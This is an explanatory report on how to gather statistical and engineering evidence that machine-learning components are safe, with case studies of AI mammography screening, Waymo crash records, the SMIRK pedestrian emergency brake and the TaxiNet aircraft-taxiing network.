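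The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Interval cancers matter because they include tumours that the readers overlooked. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers respectively.

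That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than the standard by more than a margin chosen in advance, and it did. A trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

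Results for other outcomes were clearer. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it among women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are harder to see. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that, with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

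The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in sensitivity. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of roughly 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have become dangerous, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up is needed to distinguish these possibilities. Even so, for a clinic deciding whether AI can safely replace a second reader in many examinations, the trial is better evidence than any list of possible model errors.

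### What the counts leave open

A crash record is evidence about the software that was driving at the time. Waymo changes its software repeatedly and pools the crashes from all its releases, because each release alone would have too few for a comparison. Its fleet drives 4 million miles a week. If Waymo moved the whole fleet to a new release and ignored everything it knew about the old one, it would need between three and four weeks without a serious crash to show that the new release was no worse than human drivers. The same comparison for fatal crashes would take about eight months without one. To show that the new release's rate of serious crashes was no higher than Waymo's past average, it would have to drive another 271 million miles, the length of its entire record, without a serious crash. Waymo evaluates each release in advance against separate acceptance criteria instead, and uses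 the crash record as a later check on that process.

The crash record also reflects the particular streets where Waymo drives. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile on Waymo's San Francisco routes as on its Phoenix routes, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new cities or to other companies. In a new city, even a record with no serious crashes is weak evidence at first. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about two serious crashes on average, and none about 15% of the time.

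An average can also hide a particular hazard. Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes combines a 95% reduction at intersections with a 41% reduction in front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had nine head-on crashes against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance. If a new defect caused one serious crash every 100 million miles, it would almost double Waymo's rate of serious crashes, but the published reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to about 90%. A fault that has not yet injured anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus, would not change that figure at all. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

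Finally, other people bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. To rule out a given death rate with a clean record, a fleet must drive far enough that a system with that rate would cause three deaths on average. If the new system's death rate is at least that high, people will probably die before anyone knows. The Swedish trial limited this risk by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A driverless taxi has no equivalent human check, and pedestrians do not choose to take part.

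Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, but US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and not the miles they drive. The IIHS researchers therefore could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors. They also had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 736 usable crashes by hand. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

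### Getting more from the same tests

One reply to the problem of new surroundings is to record how the system performs in each kind of situation and then weight the results by how often each occurs. Engineers call this description of use an operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the idea to image classifiers and other learned models that sort inputs into categories. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates how much of each region the model gets wrong, including when the input changes slightly. The overall estimate is

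probability of error = sum over all regions of (share of use × share misclassified)

Detector A from the campus example missed 0.5% of people standing and 30% of people lying down. If 2% of the people it encounters are lying down, it misses 1.1% of people overall. Before sending a vehicle to a rehabilitation clinic where 10% are lying down, the operator can use the same test results to predict a miss rate of 3.5%.

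The estimate depends on how accurate the profile is. If nobody expected fog, the profile gives it no weight, and error estimates for rare situations may rest on a few examples. The result is also an error rate rather than a risk, so Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis and a fault tree, which they use to turn a safety target for the whole system into a limit on the model's errors. Their method makes generic test results more useful within a safety-specific analysis.

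A second reply uses evidence about the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the 115,000 years for a single aircraft by assuming that engineers know only that it has not failed. In practice, engineers have also reviewed its design and code. Suppose this makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. If it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 4%, even under the least favourable assumption about how often any remaining fault would cause a failure. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, greatly reduces the amount of testing needed.

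Bloomfield and Rushby combine it with gradual deployment. A new aircraft type might need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each year's experience supports flying a larger fleet the next year. Koopman objects to this "bootstrapping" when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have well-founded confidence beforehand. He also points out that early users face a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the practice ethical as long as the initial risk is already tolerable. They cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect, so an update may be the right decision even if it resets the statistics.

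This result depends heavily on engineers' initial 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If they are only 50% confident, the same calculation allows up to a 40% chance of failure in the next 10n hours. Even 50% would be hard to justify for a learned model, because reviewers learn so little from its weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone cannot support very high confidence in any critical system, and that the usual remedy, a thorough understanding of the design, is not currently available for learned models. They accept that direct testing may be feasible for failure probabilities around one in 1,000, if the tests are a random sample of real use and someone can reliably tell success from failure. For much rarer failures, they would place simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards around the model and base most of the confidence on those. This is harder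 for a car that must distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow at 40 miles per hour, because the safeguard may need a learned model of its own.

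## A pedestrian emergency brake with a published safety case

SMIRK is an open-source emergency brake for cars that stops only for people. Radar can detect an object in the car's path, but SMIRK needs a learned model to recognise whether the object is a person or, for example, a traffic cone. The Swedish research institute RISE developed SMIRK with Lund University and several engineering companies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

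The developers concluded that the component met all its safety requirements, but the detailed test counts they published do not support this conclusion on several points.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

The simulated car has a radar and a forward-facing camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and a program calculates how soon the car would hit each one if both kept their current speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to its pedestrian detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights. If the detector finds a pedestrian, SMIRK makes two more checks before braking at full power. A set of simple rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. A runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response, rejects objects that look unlike the training images.

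The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on the detector's training images, so it reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. The monitor was unreliable on close-up images, so the developers switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. They also made SMIRK ignore an object in all later images once the monitor has rejected it.

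*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an early account of the design, describes the monitor as protection against missed pedestrians. In the finished system, the monitor can only cancel braking, so it protects against needless braking instead. If it wrongly cancels braking for a real person, it adds a missed pedestrian.

The operating domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright, so SMIRK is not designed for the person lying on the path in the campus example.

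### From two hazards to a set of tests

The developers followed the University of York's AMLAS method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Establish what the rest of the system needs from the model.
2. Turn those needs into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Specify and collect the data.
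4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that had no part in its development.
6. Install it in the system and test it there.

Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. The developers fill in the templates with their own evidence, and together the parts form the safety case.

A workshop of all the partner organisations identified two hazards for SMIRK. It might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal. The participants considered this hazard highly controllable because the driver can still brake. SMIRK might also brake for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking. That could also be fatal, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

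From here, the chain from hazard to test resembles the military one. The system requirement is that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The developers then set numerical limits on the model's misses, false detections, position errors and speed. They also added robustness requirements that the model recognise pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of upright pose, size or appearance. Reviewers had proposed the size and appearance requirements during a formal inspection. None of the robustness requirements has its own numerical limit.

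Data requirements follow from the model requirements. For example, the images must show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at every walking angle, at speeds from standing still to 15 kilometres per hour, and sometimes partly out of view. The developers generated the images in the simulator to meet these requirements. They placed each of eight human figures in the same 616 scenarios, and each of five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, in 20.

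They then used different figures for each stage. They trained the detector and the monitor on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. The developers' own tests used another man and another woman. For the final verification, they held back a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. A company that had not developed the model ran these final tests.

### Where the average passed and a group of pedestrians did not

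The table below gives the main results on the verification images. The first two rows are shares of all images, including the few without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
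| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, and the monitor corrected that. The monitor removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it also discarded 2,762 correct ones, nine for each false one. This raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

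For the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3%. With the monitor on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The testers had also chosen eight slices (subsets of images that share some property) in advance, because of known weaknesses in the technology or concerns about fairness. The miss rates below are calculated from the published counts, as shares of the images that contain a pedestrian.

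| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verification images | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Men (the construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
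| Women | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

SMIRK missed more than a fifth of the pedestrians at the edge of the image, who are entering or leaving the camera's view. There are so few of these images that they barely affect the average. Even if SMIRK had missed every one, the overall miss rate within 50 metres would have been about 4%, well below the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in their log of known errors, but no requirement sets a limit for this slice.

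The poor figure for children is mostly harmless because nearly all the misses were more than 80 metres away, where a child occupies only a few pixels and SMIRK does not have to react. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed 0.8% of children. Borg and colleagues examined this slice closely because it was the most troublesome, and showed that it met the limits.

The construction worker is a more serious problem. The 3.8% in the table covers all distances, but every correct detection that the monitor discarded was within 50 metres, and 2,546 of the 2,762 were of the worker. Each figure appears in about a third of the images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of the images showing him there. That exceeds the 7% limit and conflicts with the requirement to recognise pedestrians regardless of appearance. The monitor probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object because work clothes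 look unlike anything the three training figures wore.

This problem was barely visible in the developers' own test images, where the monitor discarded only 20 correct detections within 50 metres. It appeared when the verification team ran a broad set of scenarios with figures the model had never seen, and only when the results were broken down by both figure and distance. Nobody had listed construction workers as a hazard, so finding the problem was a success for generic testing.

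Permanent rejection makes these errors worse. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image gets another chance a tenth of a second later, but if the monitor rejects the pedestrian in the first image, SMIRK will not brake at all. At 45 kilometres per hour or less, a stationary person is within 50 metres when the four-second warning begins. If the first image is typical of those at that range, SMIRK would fail to brake for a construction worker in roughly one encounter in twelve.

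### Testing the whole brake

Scores on single images can also make the system look worse than it is. The testers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. A badly drawn box around a real pedestrian therefore counted as a false detection, even though braking would have been right. Borg and colleagues give this as a reason to test the complete system.

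The testers ran the system with the car driving in the simulator, where braking changes the camera's next images. The scenarios varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting side, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. These options allow 2,430 combinations, from which a program selected 25. Another 13 scenarios put simple shapes in the car's path. The testers then repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

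SMIRK started braking in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, as soon as the radar reported a collision less than four seconds away, and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. SMIRK never braked for a non-pedestrian shape.

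Both collisions counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK should start braking. The second also needs an explanation, because even moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have slowed the car to about 11 m/s if it had begun when the woman was 20 metres away. The radar's warning may have come late, or the brakes may have responded slowly, so the woman could have been hit even if the detector worked perfectly. The testers measured SMIRK's delay from the radar's first warning to the brake command, so that figure would not have revealed either problem.

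The selection of scenarios also had a gap. Borg and colleagues describe the 25 scenarios as covering every pair of options, but six human figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs. Only one test had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it was the one that ended at almost full speed. Some pairs may be missing because they could not lead to a collision, but that does not explain why this direction was tested only once.

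The tests also included too few runs to reveal moderately rare failures. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios and their four variations. If the system failed in one of every twelve such runs on average, all eight would still succeed about half the time. The 26 runs without ghost braking rule out only a failure rate above about 11%, even if the runs were independent and representative.

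### Triggering conditions in the car standards

The construction worker case is an example of what the car industry calls a functional insufficiency. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation, whereas the older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. In SMIRK, the insufficiency is that the monitor treats unfamiliar clothing as an unfamiliar object. The triggering condition, meaning the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency, is a person in work clothes within 50 metres.

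Under ISO 21448, developers aim to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They verify the system against the known ones, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely those still undiscovered are. They add any new scenario they find to the known ones, and change the design if the risk is too high. SMIRK's developers mostly tested against known scenarios. They covered the operating domain systematically and left automated searches for failures to future work.

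ISO/PAS 8800 is a newer specification for AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025) sets out its requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and applies some of them to a stop-sign detector. Developers must trace each safety requirement on the AI either to something the vehicle needs or to a possible cause of failure. They must also set a pass criterion for every test of an AI component and confirm that the safety requirements still hold once the AI is in the vehicle.

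They must also report any parts of the input space where the AI does not meet its requirements, so that the vehicle's designers can compensate. For SMIRK, these would be pedestrians at the edge of the image and construction workers. The designers might respond with a wider camera, a lower speed limit near roadworks or a warning to the driver whenever the monitor overrides the detector.

Under AMLAS and the two car documents, a model's score is evidence of safety only when engineers can connect it to a hazard in a particular vehicle and environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining AMLAS with a standard such as ISO 21448, because AMLAS covers only the learned component.

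### Choosing test data by cause or defect

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a weakness in development can lead to an accident. Such a weakness, for example a gap in the training data, causes an insufficiency in the model. When a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, the model gives a wrong output, which becomes a failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it.

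The model leads to four kinds of evidence. Engineers can measure how often the system fails, test for particular insufficiencies, measure how many errors the safeguards catch during operation, and show that changes to the data or design have removed causes. Burton argues that no single kind is usually enough. The first kind, for example, rests on a simple ratio:

measured failure rate = inputs on which the system broke a safety requirement ÷ all inputs tested

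All the inputs meet the stated operating conditions. Like the campus detector's miss rate, the result depends on how common each kind of pedestrian is. Construction workers made up about a third of the pedestrians in SMIRK's verification images. If they were 1% of the pedestrians on a real road, SMIRK's miss rate within 50 metres would be below 1%. Beside roadworks, where nearly every pedestrian might be a worker, the miss rate would be 8% to 9%.

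For pedestrian detection, Burton pairs each type of error with possible safeguards. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs addresses false detections, while a comparison with another sensor can reveal missed pedestrians. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an image, the radar has already detected an object on a collision course, so SMIRK has the data for such a comparison but does not make it.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a procedure for finding harder test data. Testers start with a type of defect, such as missing combinations of weather and lighting, and a measure that reveals it. They add images until the measure reaches its target, then check whether the model scores worse on the enlarged test set, which would mean the new images have exposed a weakness. They can then repeat this for another type of defect, such as sensitivity to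 noise.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and on a model that marks railway tracks in images. Both models scored worse on the enlarged test sets, so the method found harder images. But a lower score does not show that the new images are dangerous or common. Estimating how often the model will fail on the road still requires a separate, representative sample.

Paterson and colleagues similarly want training data to be balanced, but verification data to contain more of the difficult, realistic cases than ordinary use would. In their stop-sign example, the testers add partly hidden signs in fog and low light. SMIRK's verification images followed the same grid of scenarios as its training images, with different figures in them, which is why only 1,031 of more than 200,000 showed a pedestrian at the edge.

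### How far the argument holds

SMIRK's thresholds are weakly justified. Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and say that their feasibility study and system tests supported it. Hawkins and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, say its examples are only for clarification. They expect the acceptable level of risk to come from outside AMLAS, for instance from the record of an existing system, a safety standard or people who know the setting. SMIRK's thresholds are not based on any such risk level, so meeting them does not show how many pedestrians the brake would fail to protect.

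The stop-sign example describes a better way to set a requirement. Hawkins starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then considers how many signs a car passes, how many images the camera records of each sign, and how far away the car must start to brake. The resulting requirement is that the model detect a stop sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. However, the document does not give the acceptable number of missed signs, so readers cannot check the 95%. It then replaces the separate limits on misses, false detections and position errors with one combined score, in which a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

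The simulator is another limitation. Almost nothing in its scenes varies except the clouds, and no object appears unless the developers put it there. A real country road has signposts, animals and shadows that might cause ghost braking, and SMIRK has never been exposed to them. Every simulated pedestrian also returns the same radar signal. Borg and colleagues warn that more realistic radar might have changed the system test results, and they cite their earlier finding that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. Their tests can help find faults in the design, but they cannot show how often the brake would fail on a road.

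The hazard list is incomplete because it covers only braking that never starts and braking that starts without need. The STPA example for the campus vehicle also included braking that starts too late and braking that stops too soon. If SMIRK's developers had listed late braking as a hazard, they would have needed a requirement on impact speed or stopping distance, and hitting the woman at 15.99 metres per second would have counted as a failure.

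The workshop's ratings are also questionable. It rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, but an emergency brake matters most when the driver has not reacted. The usual danger of ghost braking is a rear-end collision, but SMIRK's operating domain excludes other traffic. The tests could therefore show whether SMIRK braked needlessly, but not whether another vehicle would then hit the car. AMLAS does not correct such problems, because its argument explicitly assumes that the earlier hazard analysis was right.

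In response, Paterson and colleagues want developers to monitor the model after deployment and revisit the hazard analysis when conditions change. They describe a hospital system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, in which a new hazard came to light only after the system entered clinical use. The system could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a test that checked only the classification would have counted that result as correct.

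## A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

When a network steers a vehicle, each of its errors moves the vehicle and so changes the next camera image. Boeing developed TaxiNet, a network of this kind, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the taxiway ahead. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. TaxiNet is a prototype never intended for service, but several research teams have tested it in quite different ways.

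### The hazard, and two ways to test for it

The hazard is the aircraft leaving the taxiway, where it could hit a vehicle or sink into soft ground. Testing for this requires a numerical limit. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses two limits from an industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a larger angle. Other studies of the same task set the lateral limit at 10 metres or 1.5 metres, so failure rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

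In an open-loop test, the tester runs the network on stored images and compares its estimates with the true positions. A bad estimate has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the estimate goes to the controller, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the aircraft recovers from an error.

An invented example shows how far apart the two results can be. Suppose the controller acts once a second and moves the aircraft sideways by a fifth of its estimated distance from the centreline. If x is the true distance and e is the network's error, then

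new x = x − 0.2 × (x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e

If the network places the aircraft 10 metres too far to the right in every image, an aircraft that starts on the centreline will be 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres to the left of it after n images. This distance first exceeds 8 metres at the eighth image. The table compares three patterns of error over 1,000 images.

| Pattern of errors | Average error | What the aircraft does |
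|---|---|---|
| 10 m to the right in 20 successive images, none in the rest | 0.2 m | Leaves the taxiway at the eighth bad image |
| 10 m to the right in 20 images, spaced 50 apart | 0.2 m | Never strays more than about 2 m |
| A new random error in every image, with a standard deviation of 5 m | 4 m | Stays within 1.7 m about two-thirds of the time, with less than a 0.2% chance of leaving the taxiway |

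In an open-loop test, the first two patterns get the same score and the third scores 20 times worse. In the closed loop, independent errors largely cancel, because the controller steers left after one image and right after another. A persistent error makes the controller keep steering the same way until the network's estimate reads zero, by which time the aircraft is on the grass.

### Shadows, dim light and a runway intersection

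*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 4,000 runs of Boeing's TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane, each lasting 30 seconds, with the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position chosen at random. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. In just 55.2% of runs, it got within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stayed there. These figures don't estimate how often it would fail in service, because many runs began several metres off the centreline and at an angle of up to 30 degrees.

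The researchers then plotted the results against each condition. TaxiNet performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and it veered off the runway near an intersection that hid the painted markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though it did very well at noon. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

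Random testing identified the shadow as a hazard cause, and a targeted test confirmed it. In another targeted test, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of TaxiNet's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. This showed that the network, not the controller, had caused all the failures.

Retraining on new images from varied conditions reduced departures from the runway to between 0.6% and 3.9%, depending on how the team sampled the images. A version trained on extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway reached 0.5% but performed worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, a retrained network met the requirement in 82% of runs, but only 73% after further training with added intersection images. Even the best version failed to meet the requirement in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues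 consider clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

### Searching for the disturbance that causes a failure

Random runs can miss a weakness that needs a particular sequence of events. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for such sequences directly. They used their own small network, with 32 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Once a second, software cropped the camera image and reduced it to a grid of 8 by 16 grey pixels, from which the network estimated the distance d in metres and the heading θ in degrees. The rudder command was

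r = 0.015d + 0.008θ

The closed-loop tests began with 400 ordinary runs, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off the centreline and 20 degrees off course. These runs revealed no failures. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than about a metre, and its heading was within 2 degrees of correct in every run.

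At each step of the search, a verification tool called Marabou takes the current image and calculates which small pixel changes would push the rudder command furthest in a chosen direction. No pixel may change by more than a set limit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The simulator then moves the aircraft according to the resulting command and produces the next image. A learning algorithm tries many sequences of these disturbances, and its score rewards those that take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. Because Marabou calculates the pixel changes, the algorithm chooses only one number per image, which sets the direction and strength of the disturbance.

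With a limit of 0.02, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres off the centreline. The search found no failure at 0.027 either, but at 0.028, less than 3% of the brightness range, it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.04 in 11. At 0.035, the algorithm turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it swung across the centreline with enough momentum to leave the taxiway. Pushing constantly to one side was not enough. With the best of 5,000 random disturbances per image in place of Marabou, the aircraft never got beyond 5 metres at the same limit.

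The disturbances were most effective when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge. The disturbances also darkened the edge lines, which suggests that the network relied on those lines when it could not see a dash. Possible remedies include more training images of the gaps and a second camera on the left wing, which the researchers suggest testing.

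The search ranks failures by likelihood but does not estimate how often a real aircraft would fail. The ranking assumes that each second's disturbance is independent of the last and that its size follows a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the 11-step failure was more likely than the 26-step one because it needed fewer disturbances, even though they were stronger. The independence assumption greatly underestimates the probability of disturbances that affect many images in a row, such as a skid mark or a dirty lens. The search found no failure at 0.027, but one could still exist there.

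### From a table of errors to a probability

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) aims to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Simulating a camera and a 24-layer network mathematically is impractical, so the paper replaces both with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error.

They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few classes and ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. The results for heading were as follows.

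| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet classified 70% of the images correctly, but its errors were lopsided. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet was about 14 times as likely to place it in the left class as in the right class.

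The percentages in each row become probabilities in a model of the moving aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, and TaxiNet estimates its position correctly. TaxiNet has a 30.4% chance of misclassifying the heading as left, which makes the controller turn the aircraft right. The bottom row of the table then gives a 48.4% chance that TaxiNet fails to recognise the new heading. Both errors occur in succession about 15% of the time (0.304 × 0.484). The controller may still recover, because it also uses the position estimate. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences that end off the taxiway.

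The paper plots the results without printing the values, so the numbers here are calculated from its published model code. The probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.91% after three moves and 7.1% after nine. The researchers consider short sequences sufficient because a separate planner gives the aircraft a new waypoint after each stretch. But a taxi route has many stretches, so the risk over the whole route would be higher.

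### What a monitor gains, and how often it stops the aircraft

The same calculation can test a mitigation. The researchers derived rules from the activity of TaxiNet's neurons. These rules tend to hold when an estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A runtime monitor checks them for every image. If an image fails the check, the system discards the estimate and takes another image. After a set number of failures in a row, the system stops operating and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. SMIRK's monitor, by comparison, never rechecked an object it had rejected.

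The monitor rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. The researchers rebuilt the error table from the remaining 9,125 and ran the model again.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Leaves the taxiway within nine moves | 7.1% | 4.1% |

The monitor therefore cuts the modelled risk by about half over three moves and by about two-fifths over nine. This is useful, but a 4.1% chance of leaving the taxiway is still far too high. The monitor was also rather indiscriminate, since 840 of the images it rejected had the correct heading class.

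Discarding a good image does little harm if the next one passes. The researchers report that the probability of stopping the aircraft is very small. If the system allows ten attempts and each has an independent 17.9% chance of failing, all ten will fail about once in 30 million readings. But ten images taken in quick succession from almost the same place will look much alike. If a rejected image has a 90% chance of being followed by another rejection, about 7% of readings end in a stop (0.179 × 0.9⁹). Some of those stops would be justified, but an aircraft that keeps stopping on a busy taxiway is a nuisance and possibly a hazard to others. The analysis shows that the monitor can help. Testers would have to run it on real sequences of images, including Fremont and colleagues' shadows and intersection, to measure how often it stops the aircraft needlessly.

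*Assumption Generation*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, takes the more pessimistic approach of assuming that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. It then works backwards from the limits to find which estimates are safe in each true position. When the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centreline and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, three of the nine possible combinations of position and heading class are safe, because all three make the controller turn left. One of the three puts the heading in the wrong class, an error that does no harm here but that an ordinary accuracy score would penalise.

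This gives developers a test derived from the hazard. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner is using the results to help write requirements for the network. The safe sequences can also serve as a monitor, which guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits if it starts from a known position and responds exactly to every command, as the model assumes. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft without changing the sequence of estimates that the monitor checks.

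### How far to trust the probabilities

The error table comes from a sample, so it may omit rare errors. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of right, so the model assigns that error a probability of zero. By the zero-failure bound, its true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. They also could analyze only the shortest sequences within a two-hour computing limit.

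The independence assumptions matter more. At every move, the model draws an error from the table independently of the previous image. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent, and gives the monitor the same chance of rejecting an image wherever the aircraft is. A shadow lasting 20 seconds would violate all three assumptions. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* describes its results as an average-case analysis, and the industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities.

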